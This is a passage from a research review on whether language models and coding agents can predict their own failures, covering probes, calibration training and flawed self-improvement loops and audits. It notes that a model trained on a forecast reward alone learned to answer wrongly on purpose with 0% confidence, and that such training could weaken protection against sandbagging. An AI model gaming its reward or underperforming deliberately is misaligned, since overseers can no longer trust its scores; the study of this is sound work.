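With two tasks, *s* was 18%. In the large collections of runs that the researchers examined in October 2026, it was below 0.07%, so the usual AUROC depended almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks. On one collection, a forecaster that used only the agent's failure rate on its other attempts at the task had an AUROC of 0.945.

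The researchers then trained probes on the activations of two coding agents after one, three, five and ten turns. Each agent had made ten attempts at each of 500 software repairs. When the researchers compared only attempts at the same task, the probes' mean AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2, about the same as guessing. For Laguna, they had enough data to rule out an AUROC above roughly 0.55, but not a smaller effect.

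These runs came from Silva, Tu and Monperrus, who had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (July 2026). They tested the code after every edit and trained probes to read from the agent's activations whether the current version passed. The best AUROC was 0.83. Other probes predicted whether a later version would pass, and for most layers these beat guessing at least 25 steps ahead. Probes trained on one benchmark also worked on the other, with a modest loss in performance.

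The two results are compatible because one concerns whether the code passes now and the other whether the run will succeed. Silva and colleagues' probes could also have used clues that have little to do with the code. The original code fails the tests in every run, so detecting how far a run has progressed would help a probe predict whether the code passes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the activations encode the length of the run so far and which software project the model is working on almost perfectly. Silva and colleagues compared their probes with ones trained on shuffled labels. This comparison shows that the activations contain a real pattern, but it doesn't rule out that the probes used such clues.

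The result for mathematics problems is the same as for the agents' runs. David (2025) reported that a probe could predict from an answer's first four tokens whether it would be right, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, closely reconstructed the probe using answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and got 0.85. But on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare, the AUROC within a single problem was 0.496, which is about chance. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports that predictors do much worse, across several models and benchmarks, when they have to rank answers to the same question.

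Bulut found exceptions in three of the 22 problems, where a probe fitted to each problem alone could distinguish right answers from wrong ones after four tokens, with an AUROC of at least 0.78. In two of these, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. An early warning is possible when a failure begins with a visible change of approach, but most failures on hard problems showed no such change.

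Warnings also improve as a run goes on, at least for weaker agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained other predictors on agents' visible actions. For three Llama models, the AUROC within a task rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Across 17 models in another collection, stronger models were harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds for current leading models, monitors developed on small open models will seem more accurate than they would be in use.

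Knowing which tasks are hard helped more than monitoring individual runs. In replays with a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 53 tasks when it tried them in turn and 162 when a program chose them using Laguna's past success rates, updated with Qwen's results along the way. The program was also given the average number of tokens Qwen used on each task, which would have to be estimated for a new system. In a separate test on Laguna, stopping unpromising runs after five turns did not improve on this method. The researchers calculated that a monitor would need an AUROC within each task of about 0.84 to 0.93 to make stopping runs worthwhile.

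### Reading the whole answer

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, trained a more elaborate probe called Gnosis. It reads a model's activations across the whole answer, so it measures confidence after the answer is written, despite the word "Predict" in the paper's title. Its first input is the final layer's activations for every token, compressed to a fixed length. Its second is the model's attention maps, shrunk to a fixed grid, which record how strongly each token drew on every earlier one. Small neural networks summarize each input, and a final network combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is right. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters, and the model it reads stays unchanged.

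Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, which a program marked against the known solutions. Collecting the answers and training Gnosis cost about $25 for the largest model, gpt-oss-20b. They tested Gnosis on competition mathematics, new trivia questions and MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam that was not in the training data. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same answers from the text. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models.

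| Answers judged | Gnosis | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B-Instruct:** mathematics | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| **gpt-oss-20b:** mathematics | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Ghasemabadi and Niu write that Gnosis consistently outperforms large outside judges, but one of those judges, Gemini, did better on two of the three tests for gpt-oss-20b. Despite its small size, Gnosis beat two 8-billion-parameter reward models (models trained to score answers) on mathematics for the Qwen models. It took 25 milliseconds per answer, while one of the reward models took almost a second.

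These results don't show how much of Gnosis's accuracy depends on the particular attempt rather than the difficulty of the problem. The mathematics tests mix easier and harder competitions, and the paper reports no comparison between answers to the same problem. It also reports that Gnosis came close to its best accuracy after processing 40% of an answer, which could make early stopping possible, but nobody can identify the 40% point until the answer is finished. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that cutting runs at a percentage of their final length leaks information about that length. For one monitor, this leak raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63.

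Gnosis also works almost as well on a related model it wasn't trained on. A version trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judged the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model. It worked less well between models with different styles of answering. Gnosis seems to detect something common to a family of models, so an outside judge of the right kind could detect it too.

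### Whether the model uses the signal

Silva and colleagues point out that a model may not use the information that a probe reads from it. To show that a signal affects the model's behaviour, an experimenter has to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes. When Kumaran and colleagues raised and lowered Gemma 3's internal confidence signal, the model changed how often it abstained.

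Models can also give a wrong answer while their activations point to the right one. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to find the correct option in a model's activations and another to find the option the model would choose. It reports that the first probe was right more often than the model on every benchmark. This may overstate what the model "knows", since the probe was trained on an answer key and the model was not. The second probe often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy, so the activations contained both the model's choice and a separate answer that was right more often.

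The forum report *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* tested whether models act on their internal confidence, without asking them to describe it. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 could answer a question or delegate it to a teammate, and the report compared each choice with whether the model had answered that question correctly in an earlier test. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model answered exactly the questions it had previously gotten right and delegated the rest. Most models did better than chance, but the highest correlation was 0.32, and some of that may come from surface cues such as the length of the question.

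### Whether a model can observe itself

If a model has access to information about itself that an outsider lacks, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model given the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in *Looking Inward* (October 2024). They asked models about their hypothetical replies, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of their answer would be. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

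Before training on examples of their own behaviour, the models predicted that behaviour no better than always guessing the most common reply would. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 such examples and tested it on new sets of questions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 49%. They also trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama 70B's behaviour. Llama predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions followed the new behaviour.

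The simplest explanation, which Binder and colleagues suggest, is that the model works out its answer internally and then reports a property of it. This would also explain why the method failed for long outputs such as stories, which a model can't compose before it writes the first word. A model is even less able to work out a fifty-step software repair in advance. Even when a model can predict its answer, predicting failure also requires judging whether that answer is right.

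*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* tried a version that needs no special training. The researchers told a model that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that can work out what it would have said can avoid repeating it. Several newer models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that the answer had been lost. But a model could also change its answer more often by choosing more randomly, and the researchers suspect that all but one of the models used this or some other substitute for working out their earlier answer.

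Other experiments test self-observation by changing a model's activations. In concept injection, researchers compare the activations for two prompts to find a pattern that represents a concept, such as bread. They add the pattern to the activations while the model processes unrelated text, and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. Anthropic introduced this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The tested models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. However, the press report *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes* quotes the study's conclusion that "failures of introspection remain the norm."

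When a model is asked whether a concept has been injected into its internal states, a "yes" is weak evidence that it noticed anything, because the injection may simply disturb its output. *Introspection or entropy?* checks whether an injection also pushes open models towards "yes" on factual questions unrelated to the concept. It concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* reports more favourable evidence for one open model. That model almost always answered "no", but the injection slightly raised the probability of "yes", and the rise was much larger when the prompt included information about introspection. The information didn't have to be accurate, and vague and poetic descriptions worked as well.

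One way around the problem is to ask a question that a model can't get right just by being more inclined to say "yes". A researcher commenting on the forum post *skepticism about introspection in llms* described injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and accuracy rose with the size of the model. This is better evidence that models can detect a change in their activations. But a model could learn to notice an injected concept and still overlook a wrong birth year or a faulty line of code, because those errors come from its normal operation rather than from outside interference.

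## Experiments that train models to forecast their own results

Researchers have trained models to state more accurate probabilities of success. Training changes the model itself, unlike asking it to look for bugs, which lowers its forecasts, or using a probe, which can read signals the model doesn't state. The trained models are much better calibrated on familiar kinds of task, but much of the improvement comes from learning how often they succeed overall. They can also remain confident in mistakes they make consistently.

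### Why ordinary training may reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models guess because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will favour models that guess. Of ten widely used benchmarks that the researchers examined, only WildBench could give any credit for "I don't know". The researchers also asked an open DeepSeek model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

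Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, which is nine points for a threshold of 90%. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. Stating the penalty in the prompt may not be enough, since the models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested almost never abstained at any penalty. Developers would probably have to use such penalties in training too.

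This argument explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why its answers sound confident. A test that marks only the answer neither rewards nor penalizes expressing uncertainty, yet models seldom express it. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedging in 75% of models' wrong answers. Hedging only weakly predicted errors (AUROC 0.56), as 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones.

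In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the better-rewarded ones become more likely. The model answered questions about supplied text and was rewarded only for right answers. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy hardly changed, but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The training therefore made the model more overconfident on unfamiliar questions, though most of the error was already there.

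### A reward for stating the true probability

A proper scoring rule is a score that is best, on average, when a forecaster states the true probability. Suppose a model states confidence *c*, the outcome *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the true chance of success is *p*. If the reward is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², its average is

*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *c*²]
= 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)².

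Only the last term depends on *c*, and it disappears when *c* = *p*. A model with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average if it forecasts 30%, but only 0.43 if it forecasts 90%. Some similar rewards aren't maximized by an accurate forecast. With a reward of 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, the same model would earn the most on average by forecasting 0%.

Because the term *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when failure is certain, a model can earn the maximum reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model's whole response with this reward alone, its accuracy fell to zero. An improvement loop that kept changes only because they made forecasts more accurate could also favour a system that fails predictably.

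Damani and colleagues solved the problem by adding a point for a right answer, which makes the reward *Y* − (*c* − *Y*)². If the model states its true probability of being right, *p*, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose.

Adding a point for a right answer doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule can impose an unlimited penalty for a confident mistake, and this may outweigh the extra point. In a small test where a model had to predict random draws from five options, training with the logarithmic rule taught it to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. A model trained with the squared penalty instead was right 34% of the time. The logarithmic rule did not cause this problem on ordinary questions.

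### Training on single answers

Damani and colleagues' main experiment used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to detect when information was missing. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, analysed what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence in the answer. The table compares this model with the one rewarded only for right answers.

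| | Rewarded for right answers only | Rewarded for answers and forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA:** accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| **Six other question sets:** accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The fall in ECE on HotpotQA overstates how much the model learned about individual questions. A forecaster who gave the overall success rate, 62%, for every question would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.24, compared with the trained model's 0.21. Most of the improvement in the Brier score could therefore have come from learning that rate. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned about individual questions, because a constant forecast would have an AUROC of 0.50.

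The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When the model rewarded only for right answers was prompted to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model rewarded for accurate forecasts had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing an analysis. The improvement also depended on the model. The new reward cut ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

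On unfamiliar questions, the trained Qwen2.5 model was still overconfident. When it gave several different answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, although at most one could be right. Results from a single test can also be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, the model rewarded only for right answers appeared well calibrated because it states 85% to 100% confidence on every question, whatever the test, and it happened to answer about 90% of these correctly.

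In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate their chance of being correct, once before reasoning and again after answering. They scored the first estimate against the share of several attempts at the question that succeeded, and the second against the result of that particular attempt. If a model's confidence falls from 80% to 30%, a reviewer can see that the doubt arose during the attempt. On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had less than half the expected calibration error (ECE) of the best comparable model trained to give a single estimate.

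With a squared penalty, the best in-advance forecast is the true chance of success, whether it is scored against a single result or the average of several attempts. Averaging mainly makes the training signal less noisy. The researchers argue instead that scoring an in-advance forecast against a single result is a mismatch, because the model can't predict how that attempt will go.

### Training an agent to forecast at every step

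In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP trained an agent to forecast the results of its tasks. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and worked in three text-based environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, adventure games in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. At every step, it chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole task would succeed. Hathidara scored each stated confidence *c* against the final outcome *Y*, using the reward 1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

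The experiments began with recordings of the untrained agent. The model learned to predict how these runs would end, without acting in the environments itself. The table gives the AUROC on recordings the model had not seen in training, with each step counted as one forecast.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
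| Step number and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Token probabilities before training | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained agent's confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. The agent had still learned more than these two quantities, because removing their effect left its AUROC at 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81 in the three environments, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training. The WebShop figures are uncertain because the test included only about 20 successful steps.

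The last row of the table uses the untrained model's token probabilities, treating the model as confident when it strongly favoured one token. This signal beat the trained model's stated confidence in ALFWorld and came close in the other two environments. After training, the signal's AUROC fell below 0.5 in TextWorld and WebShop, so training a model to state better forecasts can destroy another useful signal.

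Hathidara then trained the agent as it worked in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the share of tasks solved stayed near 20%. Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Failed runs last longer than successful ones, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its Brier score ended between 0.044 and 0.054, the range a forecaster would get by stating the overall success rate at every step.

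To find out what else the agent had learned, Hathidara calculated AUROC in four ways, each comparing different pairs of forecasts. The top three rows of the table cover the first three steps of each run, and the bottom row covers all steps.

| Forecasts compared | Untrained agent | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Average forecasts for different tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
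| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Attempts at the same task, at the same step | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Forecasts at any two steps can differ because of task difficulty, the length of the run so far, or the quality of the attempt. Averaging the forecasts for each task isolates difficulty. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at the same step number also removes the effect of run length.

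All four trained agents improved when Hathidara compared any two steps, but none clearly improved at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both kinds of attempt before and after training, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The design may also favour learning about tasks, because agents trained on groups of six attempts at the same task. When all six ended the same way, the agent could learn nothing from them about what separates good attempts from bad ones.

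Training mainly helped the agent identify difficult tasks earlier. At the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, its AUROC across all runs rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. After a few steps, the untrained agent could already rank tasks well. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the early steps, it would have solved 36% of them, compared with 35% to 36% for the trained agents. Earlier recognition can still save the work of starting a task that will fail.

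In TextWorld, the trained agent improved at comparing attempts at the same task in the first three steps, but its AUROC was only 0.51. An agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format reached 0.52, so the improvement is weak evidence that the reward for accurate forecasts helped. In WebShop, the working agent solved fewer than 2% of tasks, too few for a useful comparison.

### What trained confidence follows

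A model trained to predict its own accuracy might learn to notice when it lacks knowledge, or it might learn a shortcut. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tested this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026) with ten small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning. The researchers measured accuracy on each question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They then trained a copy of the model, with a probe attached, to predict this probability before answering, and tested it on topics left out of training.

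Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this figure used the probe's output instead of stated confidence, so comparing the two overstates the effect of training the models.

The researchers also compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which they calculated from the probabilities *q* that the model gave to the *M* options:

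consistency = 1 − *H* / ln *M*, where *H* = −Σ *q* ln *q*.

Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly across the options. It doesn't depend on which option is correct.

On medical topics left out of the training, such as ophthalmology, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was higher, at 0.99 against 0.84 for consistency. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, which was similar to the training questions because they included easy addition and harder multiplication. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence also followed consistency. Across all the test questions, the forecasts tended to follow consistency more as the questions got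 further from the training data.

Early in training, the models' confidence followed the consistency of their answers on both the training and test topics. With further training, they learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but for science and medicine this did not carry over to the test topics. They seem to have learned how often they got those questions and similar ones right, which an outsider could also learn from the same results.

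### A mistake the model always makes

Suppose a medical question has four options, and a model gives 94% to a wrong one and 2% to each of the others, including the right one. Its accuracy is 0.02. In the formula above, *H* is about 0.29 and ln 4 is about 1.39, so its consistency is 0.79. If the model gives 94% to the right option on another question and 2% to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.94, but its consistency is still 0.79. A forecast based only on consistency has to be the same for both questions.

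Training can't correct this if consistency is the only signal available. Suppose the model answers 100 questions with this consistency, and its favoured answer is right on 85 and wrong on 15. Its average accuracy is 0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.02, or about 80%. Forecasting 80% for every question minimizes the squared error, because a lower forecast would add more error on the 85 than it removed on the 15. The forecasts are then perfectly calibrated as a group, although the model will almost certainly fail 15 of the questions.

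A person who reviewed only answers with forecasts below 50% would miss all 15 of these mistakes, and asking the questions again wouldn't reveal them. The calibration score doesn't reveal them either, because it averages the 15 failures with the 85 successes.

The same pattern appeared in the real forecasts. Qwen3.5-9B gave the right option a probability close to zero on many medical questions, but its trained forecast never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one because its training text contains both, in which case nothing inside the model marks the belief as false. Further training can teach the model to predict failure on such questions, but only if someone has graded its answers to similar questions.

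Consistency becomes a better guide to correctness as models improve, because the answer a more capable model gives most often is more likely to be right. Models that reason before answering may also catch some of these errors by reaching a contradiction. The study did not test reasoning or models with more than about 15 billion parameters, so it can't show how common these errors are in leading systems.

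### New subjects, later versions and larger models

Forecasting skills often transfer between similar sets of questions. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that a method trained on trivia questions worked almost as well on other sets, including one of science questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also reports better calibration when researchers trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on another.

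Forecasting is harder when the task is of a different kind from those used in training. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no reliable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics, and *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained in one domain did not consistently work in another.

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) used Damani and colleagues' method to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then tested it on factual questions. Its ECE rose from 0.105 on mathematics to 0.354 on factual questions, and its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.67.

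Their own method, CoCal, makes forecasts with a small separate network. As the main model learns to solve problems, CoCal saves its activations and whether each answer was right, then trains the network on these records. One version had almost the same ECE on mathematics (0.103) and factual questions (0.104). Another version's AUROC fell from 0.90 on mathematics to 0.73 on factual questions, still the best of the trained methods on those questions. Asking the main model each factual question ten times and measuring how often its answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.74 without any training in forecasting. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that consistency is the signal that transfers best, although agreement alone was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.32.

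Using a separate network also avoids the risk of making the model worse at the task. In Ni and colleagues' comparison, the model trained with the combined reward solved 54% of mathematics problems, while the one trained only to solve them solved 64%. Damani and colleagues had found a loss of less than one point on HotpotQA with a different model, so the size of the loss seems to depend on the model and the training. With CoCal, however, the main model doesn't learn to state better forecasts itself.

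There is some evidence that a forecaster can keep working as the model changes. Ni and colleagues trained the separate network on data from one of three stages of the main model's training and tested it on another stage. Its AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 and its ECE between 0.09 and 0.12. All three stages came from a single training run of 120 steps, so the model probably changed much less than it would between releases. The network was also less reliable on models trained with the combined reward, especially at later stages. Ni and colleagues suggest that learning to write about uncertainty had changed those models' activations too much.

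Forecasters trained without graded answers may transfer more easily to new subjects. *BaseCal* (2026) trains on questions without answer labels, using signals from the model before it was trained as an assistant. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. But a method that relies on the model's own beliefs can't be expected to detect which of them are consistently wrong.

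Results for larger models are encouraging but limited. CoCal also worked with a 14-billion-parameter model. Finlay and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model, which had the best ECE on mathematics but not the best Brier score or AUROC. When Hathidara trained a 14-billion-parameter agent, its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, a change small enough to be due to chance.

None of these experiments trained a leading commercial model. If the method worked on one, it could also weaken the protection against sandbagging that Barkan and colleagues described.

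## Theory of how self-assessment errors affect an improvement loop

An improvement loop can use self-assessment to choose what to work on and to judge whether a change helped. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) assigns these jobs to separate parts of its framework. The model selects the data it will learn from, and an evaluation layer measures its progress. Errors in choosing what to work on send effort to the wrong tasks, and errors in judging changes lead the loop to keep ones that do nothing or do harm.

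### Choosing what to work on

Take an invented example. A system faces 1,000 tasks and would fail 300 of them, and its loop has the budget to work on 300. It picks the 300 with the lowest in-advance confidence. Assume that the forecast scores for solved and failed tasks follow normal distributions with equal variance, and that their means lie *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2),

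where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. An AUROC of 0.62, which GPT-5.2-Codex reached before attempting software repairs in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, corresponds to a *d* of 0.43. An AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to 1.47.

| | Guessing (AUROC 0.50) | AUROC 0.62 | AUROC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures among the 300 lowest forecasts | 90 | 122 | 198 |
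| Tasks forecast below 50%, if forecasts are calibrated | 0 | 22 | 235 |
| Tasks forecast below 50%, if every forecast is 20 points too high | 0 | 0 | 121 |

If a system fails 300 of 1,000 tasks, picking 300 tasks at random for it to improve on finds 90 failures on average. Picking them by forecasts with an AUROC of 0.62 finds only 32 more. The other 178 picks are tasks the system can already solve, and 178 failures are missed.

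Uniform overconfidence does not affect the first row, because adding 20 points to every forecast, capped at 100%, leaves the same 300 tasks at the bottom. But it would make a loop that works on every task with a forecast below 50% miss more failures. With an AUROC of 0.85, calibrated forecasts would put 235 tasks below 50%, including 168 real failures. With 20 points of overconfidence, only 121 tasks would fall below 50%, including 101 real failures.

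The weaker forecaster does badly under this rule even when it is perfectly calibrated. It can barely tell the tasks apart, so its forecasts stay close to the overall success rate of 70%, and only 22 fall below 50%. If it is overconfident by 20 points, none of its forecasts fall below 50%. GPT-5.2-Codex was overconfident by 35 points, so a loop that used its forecasts this way could easily select no tasks to work on.

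The example so far assumes that the forecaster's errors are random. If they were also independent from one round to the next, repeated rounds would make up for a weak forecaster. At an AUROC of 0.62, the loop has a 41% chance of selecting each failure in a given round, so over five rounds it would select about 93% of the failures at least once, even if it repaired nothing in between.

Repeating the loop does not help if the model is always confident about one kind of failure, such as the consistent wrong answers that training on forecasts failed to remove. Suppose 240 of the 300 failures get the lowest forecasts and the other 60 get the highest. The AUROC is 0.80, and the first round finds 240 failures, more than the forecaster with an AUROC of 0.85 found. After the loop repairs those, the next round finds none of the remaining 60, although 300 tasks picked at random would include about 18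 of them. Later rounds also find none, as long as the repairs don't change the forecasts.

A small random check would expose the problem. If the developers graded the model's attempts at 50 tasks drawn at random, they would have only about a 4% chance of missing all 60 failures. The sample would have to include tasks the model predicts it will almost certainly pass, which a loop guided by forecasts skips.

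### Picking the best of several noisy scores

An improvement loop needs a development signal, which is the score or judgement it uses to choose which changes to keep. This signal may be a test result or the model's confidence in its work after finishing it. An audit tests the claimed improvement using tasks and a grader that the loop did not use to make those choices. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) proves two results about how the development signal and the audit can mislead.

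They write *u*(*c*) for the true expected score of a candidate system *c*, and *r*(*c*) for its score on the development signal:

*r*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) + *e*(*c*),

where *e*(*c*) is the error. Their first proposition describes a loop that achieves nothing. It scores the initial system *s*₀ and then *N* proposals, none of them better or worse than *s*₀, and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution, with standard deviation σ. The expected number of accepted proposals is

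1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1),

because the *i*-th system scored has a one-in-*i* chance of being the best so far. That is about 4 acceptances in 99 proposals. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected gain on the development signal is

σ · *m*₍*N*+1₎,

where *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal variables. For 100 systems it is 2.51. An audit whose own errors average zero would show an expected gain of zero.

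For example, suppose the loop scores each candidate on 100 tasks and the system solves half of them. If the results are independent, σ is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. After 99 useless proposals, the loop would report an improvement of about 12.5 points.

The same effect exaggerates real improvements. Suppose the true quality of 100 candidates varies around that of the current system with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the scores have the same 5-point error. On average, the best-scoring candidate would appear about 13.5 points better than the current system but would actually be only 1.9 points better, with scoring error accounting for the rest of the apparent gain.

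These figures depend on the errors being independent. Candidates scored on the same tasks often have similar errors, and the shared part cancels out when the loop compares them. If the errors were perfectly correlated, a loop in which no candidate was actually better would accept none of them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore treat their result as a reference point, not an upper limit on the error in real loops.

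The false gain grows with the number of candidates scored, so a judge that takes little compute can increase it by letting a loop try more of them. Developers can estimate the false gain by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, which can't guide it towards better changes. They can also require a larger margin before accepting a change, or test the final system on new tasks. Reusing those tasks to choose the best version would reintroduce the selection effect.

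### Errors that survive the audit

Averaging more scores reduces random error, but it does nothing about a judge that consistently overrates certain work, such as long or plausible answers. For their second proposition, Chen, Zhu and Zheng split the development error into a systematic bias *b*(*c*) and noise ε(*c*). The audit has its own error:

development error = *b*(*c*) + ε(*c*)
audit error = λ*b*(*c*) + ξ(*c*).

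The coefficient λ measures how much of the judge's bias the audit shares. It is 0 if the auditor's errors have nothing to do with that bias, and 1 if the auditor is the same judge used in the same way. If the remaining audit error ξ averages zero for every system the loop might select, then

expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ · E[*b*(*S*_final) − *b*(*s*₀)],

where E is the expected value and *S*_final is the system the loop ends with. If the loop's judge overrates the final system by 20 points more than the initial one and λ is 0.5, the audit will overstate the improvement by 10 points. Using new tasks doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the grader.

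Selection tends to increase the bias. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidates favours those that are better, those that were lucky and those the judge overrates. The luck disappears on new tasks, but an auditor that shares the judge's bias will overrate the same candidates. If every accepted change raises *b* by at least δ and none lowers it, the audit overstates the gain by at least λδ times the expected number of accepted changes.

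λ may not be zero even when the auditor comes from another company. Models from different families can share a bias, as they did in a self-play experiment described in the next section. To estimate λ, developers need a reference whose errors are independent of the judge's, such as a program that tests the claimed property or a fixed set of answers that experts have graded.

### When a model can learn from its own judgements

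A biased judge can still be useful if it rates right answers above wrong ones. Researchers study this as the generation-verification gap, which is the improvement a model can get by judging its own outputs and keeping the better ones. The idea is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure the gaps between models' abilities to write an answer, tell whether an answer has flaws, and describe a flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the ability to describe flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them. A model may therefore recognize a bad answer without being able to tell an overseer what is wrong with it.

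Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap a formal definition. If *J*(*f*) is the average quality of model *f*'s answers, and *f*\[*w*\] is the same model after a judge *g* has reweighted its answers to each question, then

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*\[*w*\]) − *J*(*f*).

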